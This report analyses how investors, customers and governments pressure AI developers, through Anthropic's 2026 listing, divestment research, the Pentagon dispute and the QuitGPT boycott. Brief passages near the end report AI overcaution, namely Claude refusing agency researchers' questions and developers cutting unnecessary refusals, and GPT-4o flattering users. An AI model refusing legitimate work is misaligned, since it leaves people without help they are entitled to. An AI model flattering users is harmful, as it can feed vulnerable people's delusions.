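The newsletter Liberation Project reports in *Anthropic IPO. The AI Bailout. Your 401k. Exit liquidity* that more than half of the institutions that ordered shares received none. The newsletter is partisan and gives no source for the figure, but a price above the advertised range also points to strong demand. If the figure is roughly right, many investors could have refused to buy on principle without leaving Anthropic short of money.

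No investor appears to have announced that it was staying out on safety grounds. Some may have done so quietly, since funds rarely explain why they pass on a share sale. The high price doesn't prove that buyers dismissed the danger. Avoiding one company's shares can't protect an investor's savings from a catastrophe that affects all of humanity, because every other investment would suffer too. A share price will therefore barely reflect the largest risk in the S-1. Buyers had more reason to seek a discount for smaller disasters, such as a lawsuit or a government order to withdraw a model. But they also had Anthropic's growth to consider, as its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

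Index funds will now add to the demand for Anthropic's shares. Since May 2026, Nasdaq has let very large newly listed companies join its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. The newsletter Liberation Project says more than $800 billion tracks that index and cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was due to join on 21 December. Only about 7% of Anthropic's shares were in the sale, so these funds will be competing for a small supply. The newsletter guesses that the shares are really worth about $5 each but gives no calculation.

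Anthropic updated the S-1 in November with its price range and newer financial results. No report describes a change to the filing in response to Levine, and he does not seem to have commented publicly since the shares began trading. On the day trading began, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

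Eleven days later Anthropic delayed its next model. The delay addressed Levine's concern about pace, but it came after the share sale, and he had wanted the company to slow down first.

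## Divestment campaigns

Mark Levine asked Anthropic to wait but did not threaten to keep New York City's money out of the company. To apply more pressure than a letter would, an investor can divest, which means selling a company's shares or refusing to hold them. Campaigners have demanded that universities, churches and pension funds divest over tobacco, fossil fuels and apartheid in South Africa.

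Divestment could change a company in two ways. If enough investors sell, the share price falls and the company's cost of capital rises, so growth becomes more expensive. Selling can also damage the company's reputation with its staff, customers and politicians, even if the share price doesn't fall. Most research concerns the share price, which is easier to measure.

### What a sale costs the company

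When investors sell their shares, the buyers pay them, so the company loses no money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, also doubt that the new owners will demand better conduct, because the investors who cared about conduct are the ones who sold.

That leaves the price. Somebody has to buy the shares and may want a discount for doing so. A lower price for the same future profits gives the buyer a higher return, and the company has to match that return when it next issues shares. In slides from 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen reduce the size of this effect to a short formula:

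rise in required return ≈ M × V × s/(1 − s) × (1 − r²)

- M is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, about 6% a year.
- V is the target's share of the whole stock market by value.
- s is the share of investors' money that refuses to hold the target.
- r is the correlation between the target's returns and those of the rest of the market.

The term s/(1 − s) measures how much more of the target the remaining investors have to hold. If investors with 2% of the money divest, the rest have to hold about 2% more of the target, but if investors with half the money divest, the rest have to hold twice as much. The last term measures how hard the target is to replace. If its shares moved exactly like the rest of the market, r would be 1 and the whole expression would be zero, because buyers could replace other shares with the target's without taking on new risk.

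Berk and van Binsbergen apply the formula to US companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its list of responsible firms. These companies make up 27% of the market, and their correlation with the firms on the list is 0.93. Funds with a social or environmental purpose hold about 2% of the money. With these figures, the return that excluded companies must offer investors rises by 0.0044 percentage points, for example from 8% to 8.0044%. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that ethical investors would need to control more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 82%, the formula gives an increase of one percentage point.

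They also tested the prediction against share prices from 2002 to 2021, comparing companies that joined or left FTSE's responsible index. Joining raised a company's price by an estimated 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero. However, the test can only measure the effect of ethical investing at its present size. Index funds of this kind held a little over $200 billion in total, out of $12 trillion in all index funds.

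Some evidence points to a larger effect. Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, studied the "sin stocks" that many institutions shun, which have earned more than their risk would seem to justify. They attribute the excess to a substantial boycott premium that is not limited to the shunned firms, and they argue that neither the risk of lawsuits nor thin trading easily explains it. If they are right, a boycott by many institutions may raise the cost of capital much more than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula suggests. Investors who keep the shares would also earn the premium, which makes the boycott harder to sustain.

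### The formula applied to an AI company

Suppose ethical investors refuse to hold one AI company worth $2 trillion. That was the highest valuation discussed for Anthropic before its listing, according to cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang*. If the US stock market is worth about $67 trillion, the company makes up about 3% of it.

One company is riskier and harder to replace than a quarter of the market, so this case needs the full formula, which also multiplies by the ratio of the target's variance (the square of its volatility) to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could drop this ratio because the two variances were about equal in their case. The estimate here assumes that the AI company's shares swing three times as much as the market, which makes the ratio 9, and that r is 0.6. Both assumptions are guesses, since Anthropic has traded for only a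 few weeks.

With 2% of the money refusing to hold the shares, the calculation is:

0.06 × 0.03 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.36) × 9 ≈ 0.00021

This is an increase of 2.1 basis points in the annual return investors want. If the company raised $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in November, investors would want about $17 million more a year, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue.

| Target | Share of market | Money that refuses | r | Variance compared with the market | Rise in required return (basis points) |
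| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US firms outside FTSE's responsible index | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | same | 0.44 |
| The same firms, with the highest industry estimate of ethical money | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | same | 10.6 |
| US firms that no socially conscious fund holds | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | same | 0.79 |
| One AI company (hypothetical) | 3% | 2% | 0.60 | 9 times | 2.1 |
| One AI company (hypothetical) | 3% | 33% | 0.60 | 9 times | 51 |

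Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the top three rows. A single AI company is easier to hurt through divestment than a large and varied group of firms, but about half of all investors would still have to divest to raise its required return by one percentage point.

The share price would fall by more than the required return rises, because the higher return applies to every future year. If investors wait an average of 30 years for their money, an increase of 2.1 basis points lowers the price by about 0.6%. Employees who own shares might notice that loss on its own, but a share this volatile moves by nearly 3% on an ordinary day.

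Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes in *אחת המשקיעות הגדולות בעולם חשפה כלי חדש לאיתור סיכונים*. If it alone refused to hold the AI company's shares, the company's required return would rise by about 1.6 basis points, and few other single investors could raise it even that much.

### South Africa's share prices

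Supporters of divestment most often cite the campaign against apartheid as an example. From the 1970s, universities and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and many of those companies left the country. In 1986 the US Congress added trade embargoes and limits on bank lending.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how share prices responded when legislators or shareholders announced new pressure and when companies announced that they were leaving South Africa. These announcements had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations. The researchers attribute this to how little business the companies did there. The student newspaper Daily Bruin (2014) covered a lecture in which Welch said that the Johannesburg stock exchange had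 not moved significantly either, even though he considered a worldwide embargo far more effective than partial selling by individual funds.

A company that earned 1% of its profits in South Africa had little to lose there, so investors had little reason to mark down its shares. An AI developer can't withdraw from its main product the way such a company could withdraw from South Africa. The South African result therefore doesn't rule out a price effect on an AI developer, but it gives no reason to expect one.

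A student campaigner at Welch's lecture, Sam Appel, objected that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one. The study cannot be used to test this claim, because share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and a campaign might leave them unchanged while persuading voters and legislators that a regime is intolerable. The anti-apartheid campaign may have helped bring about the 1986 law this way, but this is hard to prove because the same public anger could have produced both the share sales and the law.

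### When dearer capital makes a company worse

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that a divestment campaign could backfire if it did raise a company's cost of capital. They sorted companies into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output, then measured how emissions changed when financing became cheaper or more expensive. To separate the effect of financing from that of a company's own decisions, they used factors outside its control, such as the returns of other companies in its industry. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends, because higher demand makes financing cheaper for companies that pay high dividends.

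The most polluting companies emitted less per unit of output when financing was cheap, and more when it was expensive or when they came close to financial distress. The least polluting companies hardly changed, because they had few emissions to cut. Hartzmark and Shue compare the insurer Travelers, which emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, with the building materials supplier Martin Marietta, which emitted 5.1 million. Eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would save less than 1% of what Martin Marietta emits.

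Hartzmark and Shue argue that expensive financing can discourage dirty companies from cleaning up. Cleaner production needs investment now and pays off later, while an old, dirty plant brings in cash immediately. When financing is expensive, future profits are worth less, so the old plant looks better. In principle, investors could counter this by promising cheaper financing to dirty companies that improve, but their study found that sustainable funds mostly rewarded companies that were already clean.

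The main objection to Hartzmark and Shue's study is that divestment caused none of the changes in financing it examined. A company might react differently if it knew that investors had sold because of its emissions and would return if it cut them. The study also leaves the net effect on emissions open, since Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would shrink a dirty company and reduce its total emissions, even if it emitted more per unit of output.

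Divestment that makes capital more expensive for AI developers could help or hurt, depending on what the critic wants. Safety tests and stronger security cost money now and may prevent an accident years later, so a developer short of cash might cut them and release its next model sooner. Anthropic's delay soon after its record share sale fits this argument, but it is only one case. A critic who mainly wants developers to train fewer large models could welcome more expensive capital, because training needs enormous sums. No one appears to have measured either effect on AI developers.

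### When voting beats selling

An investor who sells shares also gives up the right to vote them. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting in a mathematical model of companies that pollute. Each company can pay a fixed cost to stop polluting. Each investor gives some weight, possibly zero, to the harm done to other people.

In the model, shareholder voting leads a company to clean up whenever that does more good than harm, as long as most shareholders care even slightly about strangers. Suppose that cleaning up costs a company $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $100 if it cleans up. If she values a dollar of benefit to strangers at only a tenth of a cent, the net benefit of $200 million is worth $200,000 to her, so she votes for the clean-up.

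When ethical investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy more, which undoes part of the effect. Divestment is worthwhile only for investors who care a great deal, and nobody sells unless some of them would be willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. Sellers may also break their commitment to divest, because once the company has reformed, they can profit by buying shares in dirty companies that have become cheap. In some cases, divestment pushes companies into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents.

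Broccardo and colleagues say the result depends on who the shareholders are. If most are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better. Voting also fails where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, or where a company is privately held.

The model assumes that shareholder votes are binding, though most real shareholder proposals are not, and that everyone knows how much harm the company does. Both assumptions fit AI badly. Investors can measure a factory's emissions, but they disagree about whether an advanced AI model has a one in ten or a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. A shareholder who believes the lower figure could vote against a costly safeguard without being selfish.

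The model also leaves out publicity, which Broccardo and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their analysis. Journalists may cover a shareholder vote twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes, but they can cover a divestment campaign every time a famous institution joins. A small, determined group can therefore achieve things by selling its shares that it could never win in a vote. Broccardo and colleagues cite research finding that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the media rather than by reducing its sales. If divestment influences AI developers, it will probably also do so by damaging their reputations. A sale by a well-known university could start an argument among a developer's researchers even if it didn't move the share price.

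### Who has sold shares in AI companies

There is no known case of an AI developer changing its conduct because an investor sold its shares, and no clear case of an investor selling on safety grounds. This finding is weak because it rests on a single news search for investors that had sold or barred a developer's shares over safety, which found Levine's letter but no sale. The search did not cover funds' published exclusion lists, university endowments or investors who had turned down private funding rounds, so it may well have missed cases.

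The closest case concerns military use and surveillance. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand disclosed that it had sold its shares in the US software company Palantir and would not buy more. Storebrand objected to Palantir's sales to Israel for use in the occupied Palestinian territories and feared that holding the shares could breach international humanitarian law. According to press reports at the time, the stake was worth about $24 million, and Palantir had not answered Storebrand's questions since April.

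Storebrand's stake was about 0.025% of Palantir's market value. Palantir's shares rose by more than half before the end of the year, for reasons unrelated to the sale. Storebrand achieved its stated aim of not owning a business it considered complicit, but there is no sign that Palantir changed its work for Israel.

Storebrand's decision differs from a safety divestment. Palantir builds software around AI models and is not known for training the most advanced ones itself. Storebrand objected to how a particular customer was using the product, and it could point to existing law. A fund that sold a developer's shares over catastrophic risk would be objecting to harm that hasn't happened and that no treaty forbids. The two kinds of exclusion could also apply to different companies. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over its limits on military use, so it might pass a test based on surveillance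 and weapons, but a safety-minded fund could cite its warning to investors about existential risk as a reason to exclude it.

Norway's wealth fund also sells shares for ethical reasons. Globes reports that it sold about half of its Israeli shares in the second half of 2025, citing a reorganization of its portfolio and some companies' involvement in the war in Gaza or operations in the occupied territories. The newspaper estimates that the fund missed more than $250 million in gains. The fund has reconsidered this policy after American intervention, which suggests that a large public fund can face political pressure when it excludes companies.

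The fund uses Anthropic's Claude to help screen its new investments for links to forced labor, corruption and fraud. It says it has often sold shares in companies with such links before other investors reacted, avoiding losses. These quiet sales protect the fund's money, but they can't shame companies that are unaware of them.

Much larger sums have moved away from AI companies for financial reasons. Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times, describes pension funds in Australia, Canada and Britain that deliberately hold a smaller proportion of US shares than a global index does. The British fund, People's Pension, has reduced US shares from 53% to 49% of its main global share portfolio since the end of 2025. The funds are worried about high prices and depending on a few companies, since large AI-linked firms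 now make up more than a third of the S&P 500 index. They have not asked AI developers to do anything.

Divesting over safety is also expensive for the seller because large AI-linked companies make up a third of the main US index. The returns of a fund that excluded them all would depend heavily on whether the AI boom continued. Lider notes that funds that diversified away from these companies have mostly lagged behind the index in recent years.

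Investors sold AI-related shares on safety news in September 2026, but not to encourage caution. The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026) reported that shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that owns about 13% of OpenAI, fell by more than 11% on the Monday after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. That is almost twenty times the 0.6% in the example above. Some sellers may have been taking profits after a strong year, and others may have been alarmed by the risks themselves, but many probably expected slower development to reduce earnings. If so, their selling raised the cost of capital for companies because the companies' leaders had promised restraint, which is the opposite of what a safety campaign would want.

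### Private rounds and suppliers that invest

Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, the public could not sell shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, because both were private. Private companies raise money in funding rounds by selling new shares directly to investors they choose. In principle, refusing to invest has the most force in these rounds, because the money goes to the company and not to another shareholder. Broccardo and colleagues mention a research review that found that divestment had little lasting effect on publicly traded shares but some effect in other kinds of investment.

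Refusing to invest works only if the company needs the investor who refuses. Suppose a developer wants to raise $10 billion and investors offer $25 billion. If a fund withdraws $500 million, $24.5 billion is still on offer, and another investor takes the fund's place. Refusals would have to exceed $15 billion before any shares went unsold, although the price might start to weaken earlier. In practice, demand has been strong. In July 2025 the press reported that Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion, and in September it closed the round at $13 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen argue more generally that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because other investors will step in. They think an ethical investor does more good by funding worthwhile projects that others consider unprofitable, which in AI might mean safety research that no developer would pay for.

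A private funding round has fewer possible buyers than the stock market, because few investors can invest a billion dollars. If enthusiasm for AI faded, a handful of sovereign wealth funds could have real influence over a developer that was short of cash. They could also set conditions on their investment, which an investor buying shares on an exchange can't do.

Several of the developers' largest investors are also their suppliers. In November 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Such a supplier earns money both from any rise in the value of its shares and from what the developer spends on its products. If a chipmaker makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of sales, and the developer spends the whole investment on its chips, the chipmaker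 gets half its money back as profit. It can therefore accept a lower return on the shares than a pension fund would, and can invest in place of one that divests.

Suppliers have little reason to ask AI developers for caution, because a developer that trains fewer models buys fewer chips. Campaigners could instead appeal to the shareholders of publicly traded suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but these companies finance much of their investment from profits, so a lower share price would barely restrict them. Their bonds may be a better target, because large technology companies have begun to borrow heavily to build data centers, and investors can withhold new money by refusing to buy new bonds.

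## Customers' demands

An AI developer can usually replace an investor who refuses to buy its shares, but a large customer is harder to replace. In the last week of February 2026, the US Defense Department cut off Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and consumers began deleting ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI had accepted too few limits.

### Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons, which choose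 and attack targets without human involvement.

In early 2026 the Department of War said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems if Anthropic refused. It also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude's use. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

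The deadline was Friday 27 February, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026). Amodei refused publicly the day before. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would have allowed this. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable. He said he had offered to work with the department on reliability and that it had not accepted.

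On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change the company's position and that it would sue. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. The next day, the company offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the department had a replacement.

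Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which summarizes reporting by Al Jazeera and Reuters, says the designation led to the cancellation of Anthropic's military contracts. The $200 million was about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates its total loss at billions of dollars in missed business, but it made that estimate during a lawsuit and no court has tested it.

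The department had stated the consequences beforehand, and Anthropic accepted them to keep a limit already in its contracts. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers and new subscribers, but refusing in the hope of profiting from the publicity would still have been a large gamble against its own government. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The motive was national security, and he names no customer or critic who asked for the cutoff.

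Anthropic and the department still disagree about how much Anthropic refused. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's terms also forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Amodei says there were only two exceptions and that, to his knowledge, they had not held back military use of Claude. He also says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation, but the government gave the appeals court evidence that the company had said one potential operation would break its terms. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the department used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so it evidently found the models useful despite the dispute.

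### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because the department had relied on two laws, with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
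| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court held that the second law is broader than the one the San Francisco judge applied and does not require hostile intent. The court did not say she had misread her statute. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter a model after delivery. The department had skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the majority considered this harmless. The dissenting judge thought the second law also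 requires malice.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that part of the department's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. So Anthropic apparently made Claude refuse less for this customer while keeping its two exceptions.

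A court has now accepted a model's refusals as evidence of a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that sells to the military therefore has a reason to loosen its restrictions before anyone threatens it.

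On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The press had reported no decision by 4 December. Meanwhile, defense contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

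### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the same day Hegseth announced the designation. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that the campaign took off in early February, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that supporters also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group backing Trump. The agreement gave the campaign a second grievance and far more attention.

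QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total includes people who canceled, people who pledged to stop using the app and people who only shared the news. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

App analytics firms and card data give better measures, though each has a weakness.

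| Measure | Change | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT uninstalls in the US, 28 February | Up 295% in one day | No absolute number |
| ChatGPT's daily US users, 28 February | Down 13% in one day | It was a Saturday |
| ChatGPT uninstalls against a year earlier | Up 413% in March and 132% in April | ChatGPT probably had more users to lose than a year earlier |
| ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users | 45.3% in January, 38.1% in April | The share was falling before the agreement |
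| Claude's share of the same users | 1.5% in January, 13.1% in April | New features also attracted users |
| US consumers paying for Claude | Up about 75% from January to June | No business customers; growth began before the dispute peaked |

The uninstall figure for 28 February comes from Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), published by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. News reports repeated it widely, but nobody can use it to calculate how many customers ChatGPT lost without knowing how many people normally delete the app in a day. Lee also found that ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Use may normally dip at weekends, which would explain some of Saturday's fall.

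The backlash did not fade immediately. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were still high two months after the agreement. But uninstall figures don't include new downloads. The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March, and that its share of daily users had already fallen in each of the three months before. Apptopia attributes the decline to competition. Its May edition gives the January and April shares.

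Claude's gains are easier to connect with the dispute. Its US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude was so much smaller than ChatGPT that a few users switching made a large difference to it. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

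Some of Claude's new customers would have come anyway. The card data come from Indagari, an analysis firm that tracks about 28 million US consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports the 75% rise. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest growth between late January and the end of February, mostly before the refusal, and attributes the growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Gains Momentum Amid Feud with DOD* reports that the same data showed OpenAI still adding paying subscribers quickly.

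The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimated what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5% of them were paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions at about $20 a month. That would be $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion OpenAI aimed to earn in 2026.

### What OpenAI changed in three days

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February and added new terms on 2 March. Both versions appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

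The original terms allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The department could have argued that monitoring under some rules was not unconstrained, or that records anyone could buy were not private. Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through the use of commercially acquired personal data. This addresses the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

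The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that is a by-product of something else. The new clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a court might read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's muddled explanations only raised more questions. The department had reportedly not signed the revision by 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

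RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that Altman mentioned no change on autonomous weapons. The published clause stops the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud, not on devices in the field, uses its own safety software and keeps its own cleared staff involved. It argues that this rules out autonomous weapons. The arrangements were in the agreement from the start, so they did not result from the protest.

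The revision was a policy response, and nobody outside the government and OpenAI can see whether it changed how the military uses the models. The revision came after users had started to leave but long before OpenAI could have measured a serious loss of revenue.

Employees complained as well as customers. Townhall reported that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a statement during the dispute, and Altman first announced the new terms in an internal memo, which he then reposted publicly. A chief executive worried mainly about subscribers would have had less reason to write to staff first. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) reports that Altman admitted in the same post that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. Subscribers, staff and journalists all objected over the same three days, so the dates don't show how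 much each group influenced the change. The change also required little of the department, which according to OpenAI already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Consumers have also pressed OpenAI to change how its models behave, with mixed effects on safety. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbots, describes two episodes from 2025. In one, a spring update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users so heavily that many called it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. The flattery that annoyed customers was also a safety problem, because a flattering chatbot can encourage a user's delusions.

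In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it promoted as better at programming and less likely to invent facts. Many users missed the older model's manner, and Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October he promised a version of ChatGPT that could "act like a friend" for those who wanted it. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and now planned to relax those limits for most adults.

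*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed posts from Keep4o, a movement to save GPT-4o. Users wrote about companionship, loss and practical help, and some organized petitions or discussed switching to other services. The warmth these customers were attached to also makes a chatbot risky for a vulnerable person. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o.

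Developers treat a lower refusal rate as a selling point. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised fewer unnecessary refusals than in earlier models. In June 2025 it said its Claude Gov models for national security customers refused less when handling classified material. Refusing less doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, since refusing to discuss a common medicine protects nobody. But customers notice a pointless refusal immediately and rarely notice that a model has become slightly easier to misuse.

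### What business buyers and insurers ask for

Before buying software, companies usually send the supplier a security questionnaire. Industry groups publish standard versions, and the Cloud Security Alliance now has one for AI. Typical questions concern who can see the customer's data, how long the supplier keeps it, how quickly it reports a breach and which independent audits it has passed. Questions about theft and intrusion also bear on safety, but a buyer that wants to protect its own data has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

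The clearest case of business customers changing a developer's practice concerns their own data. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI stopped training models on data that companies sent through its programming interface, unless they opted in, and limited how long it kept the data. It credited six months of customer feedback for these changes. In the same announcement OpenAI said it would stop reviewing customers' applications before launch, which it said better automated monitoring had made possible.

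Government procurement rules can also either strengthen or weaken developers' safeguards. In April 2025, the White House told agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Guidance in December 2025 told agencies buying language models to ask for documents that raters also want, such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, though its main purpose was to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause that would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic had just refused that demand.

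Insurers affect developers less directly, through the businesses that use their AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the business using the AI without cover, so the business may want the developer to bear the loss.

Customers' demands can lead suppliers to set safety conditions. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over their models' output. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who kept its built-in filters switched on. Microsoft thus used financial protection to get customers to behave more safely, as insurers have long done with factory owners.

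Insurers have less influence over the developers' largest risks. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that "no single insurer", and perhaps not the whole industry, might have enough capacity to pay after an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the nineteenth century, insurers reduced boiler explosions by inspecting boilers before covering them, which worked because explosions were common enough to price and small enough to pay for. An insurer that can neither price a risk nor pay for it will tend to exclude it, and then has no reason to inspect.

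The security incidents of summer 2026 gave business customers a reason to ask for more from developers. Anthropic's prospectus mentions that customers may demand extra contractual protections, but in connection with the Pentagon dispute. No business customer has publicly claimed credit for a change in a developer's testing or training since the incidents. Commercial contracts are usually confidential, so a bank or hospital may have obtained a concession without it becoming public.

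### Days for customers, months for raters

| Pressure | Developer's action | Time | Kind of response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon's deadline of 27 February 2026 | Anthropic refused | One day before the deadline | Costly restraint |
| Protest over OpenAI's agreement, from 27 February 2026 | OpenAI added surveillance terms | 3 days | Policy |
| Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, spring 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the update | About a week | Practice |
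| Complaints about the loss of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI restored it for paying users | A few days | Practice, but not for safety |
| Business customers' feedback on data, 2022–23 | OpenAI stopped training on their data by default | About 6 months | Practice |
| Future of Life Institute's request for whistleblowing policies, July 2025 | Anthropic published part of its policy | About 5 months | Disclosure |
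| Future of Life Institute's request that Meta answer its questionnaire, December 2025 | Meta answered the next one | Within about 7 months | Disclosure |

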